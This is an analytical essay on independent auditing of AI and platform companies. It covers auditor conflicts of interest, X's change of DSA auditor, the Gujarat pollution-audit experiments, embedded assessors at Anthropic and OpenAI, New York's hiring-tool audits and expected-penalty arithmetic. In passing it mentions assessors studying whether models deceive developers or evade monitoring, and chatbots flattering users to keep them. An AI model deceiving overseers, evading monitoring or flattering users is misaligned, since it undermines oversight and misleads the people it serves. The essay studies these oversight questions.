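Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels would show that difference. They estimated the readiness dates below in January 2026, assuming significant investment soon for the top two levels.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can't detect | Estimated cost | Readiness |
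|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs from several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| 2: moderate | Months; some model internals, sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
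| 3: high | Several years; all models, any decision, internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several audit teams, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

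At level 1, an auditor could establish that a chatbot flatters users but would largely have to accept the company's explanation. Level 2 adds decision records and interviews with product staff, so the auditor might discover that managers had rejected a fix because of its cost. But the auditor assumes that the sampled records are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If managers discussed lost revenue in a channel outside the sample, the auditor would probably miss it.

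A level 3 auditor could follow decisions like these while the company was making them, as might an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator working inside the company). Even then, the company could argue that a message about user retention was unrelated to safety. The levels measure how much confidence a conclusion deserves, so a level 4 audit could reach an almost certainly correct conclusion about hidden training runs without providing any information about flattery.

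Audit fees look affordable for the companies concerned. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue above which SB 53 counts a frontier developer as large. A company could lose much more by letting outsiders read the records of its product decisions, if those records show that it knew about a harm and left it in place to protect revenue.

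## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an auditor with full access to a company's records may hesitate to report what it finds if the company can replace it. Under the DSA, each large platform chooses its own auditor, pays for the yearly audit and can hire a different firm the next year.

This conflict of interest can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an audit earns an accounting firm $200,000 a year in profit, and the firm expects to keep the client for five more years. If a harsh report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave at once, it costs the firm $400,000 on average. A lenient report costs nothing unless somebody discovers and punishes the leniency. Reputation offers some protection, because regulators may stop believing a firm that passes everyone. But the audited company pays the fee, and it may accept a report that few people believe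 if the report satisfies the law.

A company can also benefit from choosing its auditor even when every auditor is honest. The DSA requires platforms to take "reasonable" measures against systemic risks, and honest auditors could disagree about what is reasonable. The company can hire the most lenient of them, whose opinion would still be sincere.

The DSA bars auditors who have done other work for the platform on the audited matters in the previous 12 months, who have audited it for more than ten years in a row, or whose fee depends on the result. Auditors who meet these rules still want to be rehired.

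### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about this conflict comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the ordinary one.

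| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Re-checks | Auditors expected none | Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

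The researchers also sent engineers to plants in the ordinary system, to compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had therefore wrongly passed at least 52% of plants. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

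Under the reformed system, where someone other than the plant assigned, paid and checked the auditors, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the reform applied. Because these were the same people, the difference can't be due to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

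By the end of the experiment, plants in the reformed group emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than plants in the ordinary group, a modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. More truthful audits reduced pollution here because the regulator was already prepared to act on them. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

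The experiment changed several things at once, so the effects of random assignment or central payment alone cannot be determined from it. But it shows that when companies choose their auditors, the reports can be almost worthless, even when the thing being measured is simple.

AI auditors face the same incentives, but they rarely measure anything as simple as chimney emissions. Gujarat's law set a limit in milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams testing the same chimney on the same day should get similar readings, so the regulator had grounds to suspect an auditor if they did not. There is no comparable measure of whether a chatbot makes people dependent or whether a platform has done enough to protect teenagers. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar gap in research on whether people could lose control of AI systems, where there are no settled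 methods for measuring the risk and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. If two auditors disagree about such a question, it is hard to tell whether one of them was lenient.

### How X replaced its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, chose FTI Consulting for its first DSA audit. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on a platform's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not give it to the auditor.

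FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to also consider the harm those posts could do by staying up.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. The DSA allows this if the platform explains its reasons and describes any alternative measures. X pointed out that the Commission was still investigating it, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might contradict FTI. This was true, but it hardly explains why X could not do a missing assessment in the meantime.

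X hired BDO, another accounting firm, for the second audit. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers X's compliance with 75 requirements between August 2024 and June 2025. BDO gave 51 of them a positive conclusion, with or without comments. For another 14, the relevant situation had not arisen, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures. It reached no conclusion on the remaining 10 because the Commission was investigating them.

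Those ten include the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, the ban on manipulative design, and the rules on the public archive of advertisements and on researchers' access to data. They also include the duty to notify people promptly of decisions on content they reported. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that platforms failed this duty more often than any other, with auditors giving a negative opinion on it in 43% of the year's audit reports.

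BDO withheld conclusions, following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says auditors should often withhold a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. BDO wrote that it could not identify every relevant risk or design adequate tests without more documentation of the reasons and benchmarks behind the Commission's proceedings.

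A disclaimer of opinion at least keeps an auditor from misleading the public by passing a platform while the Commission holds damning evidence against it. But the auditor could instead limit its conclusion to the evidence it has seen. Holznagel doubts that the law permits disclaimers for this reason. Albert adds that auditors who stay silent until the last appeal is over could withhold their opinion for years on the duties that most need scrutiny. When he wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the practice.

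The overall opinions don't show most of this. Under the EU's audit rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so FTI's findings were enough for a negative result in the first year. BDO also gave X an overall "Negative", but only because it could not assess the ten duties. It would otherwise have given "Positive with comments". The auditor of Facebook and Instagram had the same problem and gave no overall opinion. Somebody who read only X's overall opinions would see two negatives and might not notice that no similar criticisms followed FTI's.

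Changing auditors is lawful, and AliExpress also did so that year. X may have had ordinary reasons, such as price, and no published evidence proves that it wanted a less critical auditor. Other EU audit laws require regular changes because they can protect independence by ending the relationship on a date the company cannot move. X, however, decided both when to change and whom to hire, and it could predict from the industry guidance that BDO would not repeat FTI's negative findings.

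BDO declared that it met the independence rules and provided no prohibited services to X, though it does provide "related permissible professional services". Its report names the Commission as an intended reader, but BDO accepts responsibility for its opinions only towards X unless it agrees otherwise in writing. Such clauses are common in accountancy, but this one shows that the relationship remains largely between the auditor and the company that pays it.

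### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access close to that of employees. By mid-November each company had embedded assessors or agreements with them. Anthropic's assessors come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are likely to lose control of their systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, the safety evaluator Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal workings.

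| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, company equipment and workspace | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, test results and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and employees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
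| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, safety documents | Its own report, subject to redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Some assessors have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and a contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has not taken funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks.

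Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might be bought by the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though declining such an offer is also some evidence of independence.

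An assessor that takes no fee can still lose its access. Apollo's pilot ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its report on OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next one. METR's position at Anthropic is meant to be ongoing, but it depends on a voluntary commitment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the October agreement that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR, and that close social ties between their staff would disqualify an ordinary accountant. METR has disclosed such ties. Either company would damage its reputation by ending one of these publicly announced arrangements early, though letting a pilot expire would attract less attention.

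OpenAI also controls much of what its assessors can learn. It must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what they first agreed. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Critics interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also complained of limited access across the whole programme. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

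Access to a company's Slack messages matters particularly when assessing commercially driven harms. Employees described a Slack channel about GPT-4o's sycophancy, and an assessor who had every test result but couldn't read that channel could have concluded that nobody had noticed the sycophancy.

Under the agreement with OpenAI described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that managers rejected a safer version of ChatGPT because fewer people returned to it. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The paper treats Apollo's right to disclose such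 limits as an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful, but readers would still not know what the employee said.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". There are reasonable safety and business reasons for this aim, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

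METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but it also contradicts the company by considering it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review is a considerable advance on METR's first work with AI developers. METR has said that its early studies of GPT-4 and Claude should not count as audits, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

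Still, these assessors mostly study whether models deceive their developers, evade monitoring or speed up AI research, rather than commercially driven harm. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for manipulation, which could be relevant to how a chatbot keeps its users. But probably none of the five assessments would cover whether a company kept a harmful feature for revenue.

### Other ways to assign and pay auditors

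Random assignment takes the choice away from the company. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove those with a conflict of interest and draw one for each company. This works best with a long and varied list. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, so a draw weighted by share of the work would have given X one of the three about nine times in ten. All three belong to the coalition that recommends disclaimers. X could not have chosen an auditor that withholds more conclusions, but it might well have been assigned one unless the Commission also ruled on when auditors may withhold a conclusion. METR's presence at both companies suggests that the list for frontier AI would be even shorter.

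AI developers could pay a compulsory levy, perhaps in proportion to revenue, into a common fund that pays the auditors. Developers would still bear the cost, but none could reward or punish its own auditor. A fixed fee creates a different problem, because an auditor profits most by doing as little work as possible. Bova and colleagues propose taking back the payment when an auditor misses a violation, which could address this problem if somebody else can find the violation.

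Governments could also employ auditors directly. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors get their powers from law, and the bank can't remove them. Governments would need to pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff, and public auditors would face political pressure. For example, Albert expects the Trump administration to react angrily to EU action against American platforms.

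Public supervision does not remove the conflict if companies can choose among supervisors. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to a different federal supervisor in 2007, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. The new supervisor, which Congress later abolished, had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it oversaw.

Rotation is easier to introduce because companies can keep paying for their audits. Its effect depends on who controls the timing. A fixed three-year term, which a company could cut short only with the regulator's consent, would have kept FTI at X for the next two audits. However, each new auditor has to learn a complicated company from scratch, which is a bigger drawback when products change every month. The DSA's ten-year limit mostly avoids this problem, but it is too long to prevent a comfortable relationship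 between company and auditor, and it doesn't stop a company from leaving an auditor early.

Re-checks could be added to any of these arrangements. No instrument measures dependency, but a second team can reproduce some of an AI audit's figures, such as the share of teenagers who switched on a screen-time tool, the number of profiled ads that test accounts received, or how often a chatbot praised a bad plan in a fixed set of conversations. The company would have to preserve the version and logs that the first auditor examined, since an update might otherwise explain a different result. Where an audit depends on judgement, a second team can at least check whether the auditor did the work it described. It could read the same interview notes and decision records and ask why the report omitted a finding. As in Gujarat, the auditor should know that re-checks will happen but not which parts of the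 audit they will cover.

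## How findings turn into penalties

In Gujarat, truthful audits reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to punish the dirtiest plants. An equally accurate finding about an AI company may not lead to any penalty. Someone has to detect the violation, establish it formally, impose a sanction and collect the money, and the company can escape at any of these steps.

### The expected penalty

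Each of these steps lowers the expected penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law sets a maximum fine of $20 million and that 100 companies each gain $2 million by breaking it.

| Step | What happens | Expected penalty per company |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 100 companies break the law | $20 million if all paid the maximum |
| Detection | The regulator notices 40 of them | $8 million |
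| Finding | It can prove a violation by 20 | $4 million |
| Sanction | It fines 10, at half the maximum | $1 million |
| Collection | After appeals and settlements, it collects 80% of the money | $0.8 million |

The maximum fine is ten times what a company gains, but the expected penalty is less than half the gain. Delay reduces it further. If the company pays four years later and discounts future money by 10% a year, an expected penalty of $0.8 million is equivalent to about $0.55 million today.

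Better detection alone would not solve the problem. If the regulator noticed all 100 companies and the later steps stayed the same, the expected penalty would rise to $2 million, only matching the gain. In Burnat and Davidson's model, too, perfect detection is not enough when penalties are too low.

The calculation leaves out lawyers' fees, bad publicity and court orders to change a product, any of which may worry a company more than the fine. It also assumes that managers estimate the odds correctly. They may fear a new law more than its enforcement record justifies, at least until they learn what that record is.

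### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Discrimination by such a tool is commercially driven if the employer keeps using it because fairer screening would cost more.

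The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

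US regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests possible discrimination but does not prove it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio also depends on which applicants the auditor can classify. Suppose another 20 people apply in the example without stating their sex, and all are women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. This worst case assumes that everyone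 with missing data belongs to the group in question. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits contained hardly any information about the tool. The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used such data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and random scores will usually show little bias even if the real tool is biased.

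### How employers decide whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a tool's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, therefore needs an audit. Another employer could use the same software without one by giving the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers how it uses the tool.

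Lobbying helped produce this narrow scope. Large employers and software vendors pressed for changes while the city was drafting the rules, according to *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute based on interviews with auditors and other experts. An early version would have required vendors to have their tools audited. The final law puts the duty on employers, who mostly lease the software and often can't give an auditor access to its data or inner workings.

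The penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500, though the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer would expect to save money by ignoring the law if its chance of paying that maximum is below about 3.7% a year.

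Publishing an audit can also be riskier than paying the fine. A ratio below 0.8 gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the fine. Lawyers might reasonably advise an employer with a bad result to keep it private.

### What researchers found

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices to candidates from 391 employers, as a job-seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that only 18 of the employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

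The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs was exempt. Others may have sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are violating the law. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff, for example.

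Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail this rule, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the evidence is what one would expect if they were.

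Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because a report often contains dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to put an audit in the 53%. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of these companies use applicant-tracking software. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, despite the yearly requirement. When they published their paper in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action by the city.

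The law did influence some employers. One employer that replied to Wright and colleagues had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that avoided such tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Auditors also told Groves that some companies had adopted broader responsible-AI practices. Groves still concludes that the law failed to make hiring fairer, and warns that companies may treat weak penalties as a cost of doing business or wait to see whether a regulator acts.

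### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was doing so (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Six months later the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the enforcement system "ineffective".

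The department relied on complaints and received two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. An applicant who never learns that software rejected them has little reason to complain, and applicants who did try to complain may not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

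The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. When the state's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. The city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office. It might have rejected some of the potential violations after a full investigation, but the difference suggests that a regulator can have the relevant documents and still miss most of the problems in them.

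All 32 companies had already published audits, and the city took their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that published nothing would not have been on those lists. The review therefore examined only employers that had at least tried to comply, so publishing nothing was safer for the others.

Timko and Schmidt summarise the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and check whether employers renewed them each year. But it cited limited resources and declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the state had found.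 Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these audits, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department did have this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could search for violations without waiting for a new law.

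### What the city has done since

The department now has more capacity to do so. Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations. Levine has made algorithmic decisions a priority. In a speech in autumn 2026, he emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

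The new rules mostly concern other matters. In October the administration proposed that companies tell customers when they are dealing with an automated service system and let them speak to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees but gives private employers no new duties. A bill introduced in May would be more relevant, because it would create an office that takes complaints about AI through an online portal and can recommend enforcement (Hoodline, 2026).

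The city has won large sums in cases that did not involve hiring algorithms. It won $131.5 million from DoorDash in September, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). This is about 240 times the yearly maximum for one continuing violation of Local Law 144. The department also won a judgment for more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution against an employment agency that charged illegal placement fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). A case about an illegal fee is much easier to start than one about a hidden hiring score, because the worker knows how much they paid and who took it.

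### Fines and company size

The European Commission has more investigators than New York City and can impose much larger fines. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark misled users, because anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. It also found failings in X's ad archive and in researchers' access to public data. X's second auditor, which had replaced a more critical one, reached no conclusion on these matters, so the Commission had to establish the violations itself, which took two years from the opening of formal proceedings.

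The checkmark is a good example of a commercially driven harm. X earned subscription income from it, and proper identity checks would have cost money and probably put off some buyers. To judge whether the €120 million fine was enough to deter X, one would need to know how much it earned from the checkmark and how much it expected to lose by changing it.

Under the DSA's 6% ceiling, a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could be fined at most €120 million. The same fine would be 0.06% of turnover for a company with €200 billion. A percentage ceiling lets the regulator impose larger fines on larger companies, whereas a fixed sum matters less as a company grows. The table shows how long a company would take to earn each maximum penalty. The laws cover different kinds of companies and conduct, so the table compares only the size of the penalties.

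| Maximum penalty | With $500 million in yearly revenue | With $20 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, one violation lasting a year: $547,500 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315, first violation: $1 million | 18 hours | 26 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315, later violation: $3 million | 2.2 days | 79 minutes |
| DSA: 6% of turnover | 22 days | 22 days |

Revenue is only a rough guide to whether a fine will deter a violation, because deterrence depends on how much the company gains from that violation. If publishing a missing report would cost $50,000, even a $1 million fine could persuade a company to publish it. But if compliance means delaying a product that earns $5 million a day, the company could pay the same fine out of the first five hours' sales. Small fixed penalties can therefore be enough to make companies produce documents but not to make them change a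 profitable product.

### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first US law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Like California's SB 53, it applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It focuses on catastrophic risks, so it leaves out most commercially driven harms.

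The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Every year, the developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

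The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. For security, the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as platforms do under the DSA.

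A critical audit report does not automatically lead to a fine. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, and must sue the developer to do so. People harmed by a model cannot sue under it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Attorney General may therefore have to decide whether to investigate without seeing the most damaging passages. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist if a case reaches court.

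The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Punishable failures include not having the audit done, not publishing a required document and not reporting a critical safety incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Based on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for a moderately thorough audit, a developer that skipped its first audit could pay about as much in fines as it saved in fees, or less if the Attorney General sought a lower amount. Most large developers would probably comply anyway, since openly defying the law would attract attention from customers, journalists and other regulators.

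The audit would make the state more likely to learn of a violation and make it harder for the developer to deny it. But even if the state detected and fully punished every first violation, the developer would pay at most $1 million for each.

### More inspections without more punishment

A second experiment in Gujarat shows that extra detection can achieve little when punishment stays the same. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to roughly double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants. The regulator also had to assign the extra inspections at random, so its staff could not choose which of these plants received them.

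The extra inspections led to more citations for violations but increased compliance only slightly. The regulator did not impose more of its costly penalties, such as closing a plant, because most of the additional violations were not extreme enough for severe punishment. A plant moderately over the limit could receive another warning letter and keep operating.

Duflo and colleagues give another reason for the weak result. When the regulator's staff chose where to inspect, they used what they already knew to target the worst plants. The researchers estimated that these inspections reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This suggests that an inspection deters a company when it is likely to reveal something the regulator will punish. The experiment doesn't prove that more detection is useless without harsher penalties.

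New York's regulator reviewed only employers that had published audits, which is almost the opposite of targeting the worst offenders. It could find better leads in discrimination complaints to federal agencies, software vendors' customer lists or audits that employers had removed from their websites. A random sample would still help it estimate how common violations are and catch companies that nobody has reason to suspect.

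### When publicity works

Bad publicity can change a company's behaviour even when no regulator imposes a fine. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from six countries and published the results for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three companies' software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

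Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first study | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
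| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved greatly within months without being fined. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so comparing those two with the named companies can't show how much the named companies would have improved without the publicity. But all three released new versions after learning of the results, and the largest gains were for the group the first study had highlighted.

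The conditions were unusually favourable for publicity to work. The researchers could count errors against known answers, rank the companies and repeat the same test later. Fixing the problem also made the software more accurate, which customers wanted. Publicity may have less effect on a company that earns more because of the harm. If a chatbot developer reduces flattery and users leave for a more flattering competitor, it has to weigh the embarrassment against a continuing loss of revenue.

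Local Law 144 also relies on publicity, since its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with biased tools. But each employer publishes its results on its own website, and the Cornell students often failed to find a notice or an audit after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Applicants who need a job also may not be able to turn one down over an impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the regulator in a standard format, for publication in one place. Journalists and researchers could then compare employers and notice when an audit disappears.

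## What several layers of oversight add

The case for layered oversight is that one check may catch what another misses. An extra layer therefore helps less if it tends to miss the same problems as the others.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has 1,000 problems and that each of three checks misses 30% of them. If the checks miss problems independently of one another, the first misses 300, the second misses 90 of those, and the third misses 27 of the 90, so 2.7% of the problems get past all three.

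Now suppose that all three checks miss the same 200 problems, perhaps because the company never recorded them. Of the other 800, the first check misses 240, the second misses 72 of those, and the third misses about 22 of those 72. In total, about 222 problems, or 22%, get through all three checks.

The general formula is

share that passes = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

where c is the share of problems in the common blind spot, m is the chance that one check misses any other problem, and n is the number of checks. Here, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³ = 0.2216.

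Part of the increase occurs because the blind spot weakens each check, which now misses 44% of all problems. But even if each check still missed only 30% overall, with two-thirds of those misses in the blind spot, about 20% of problems would pass all three. An auditor's individual success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the auditor adds to the other layers.

| Checks | Problems that pass |
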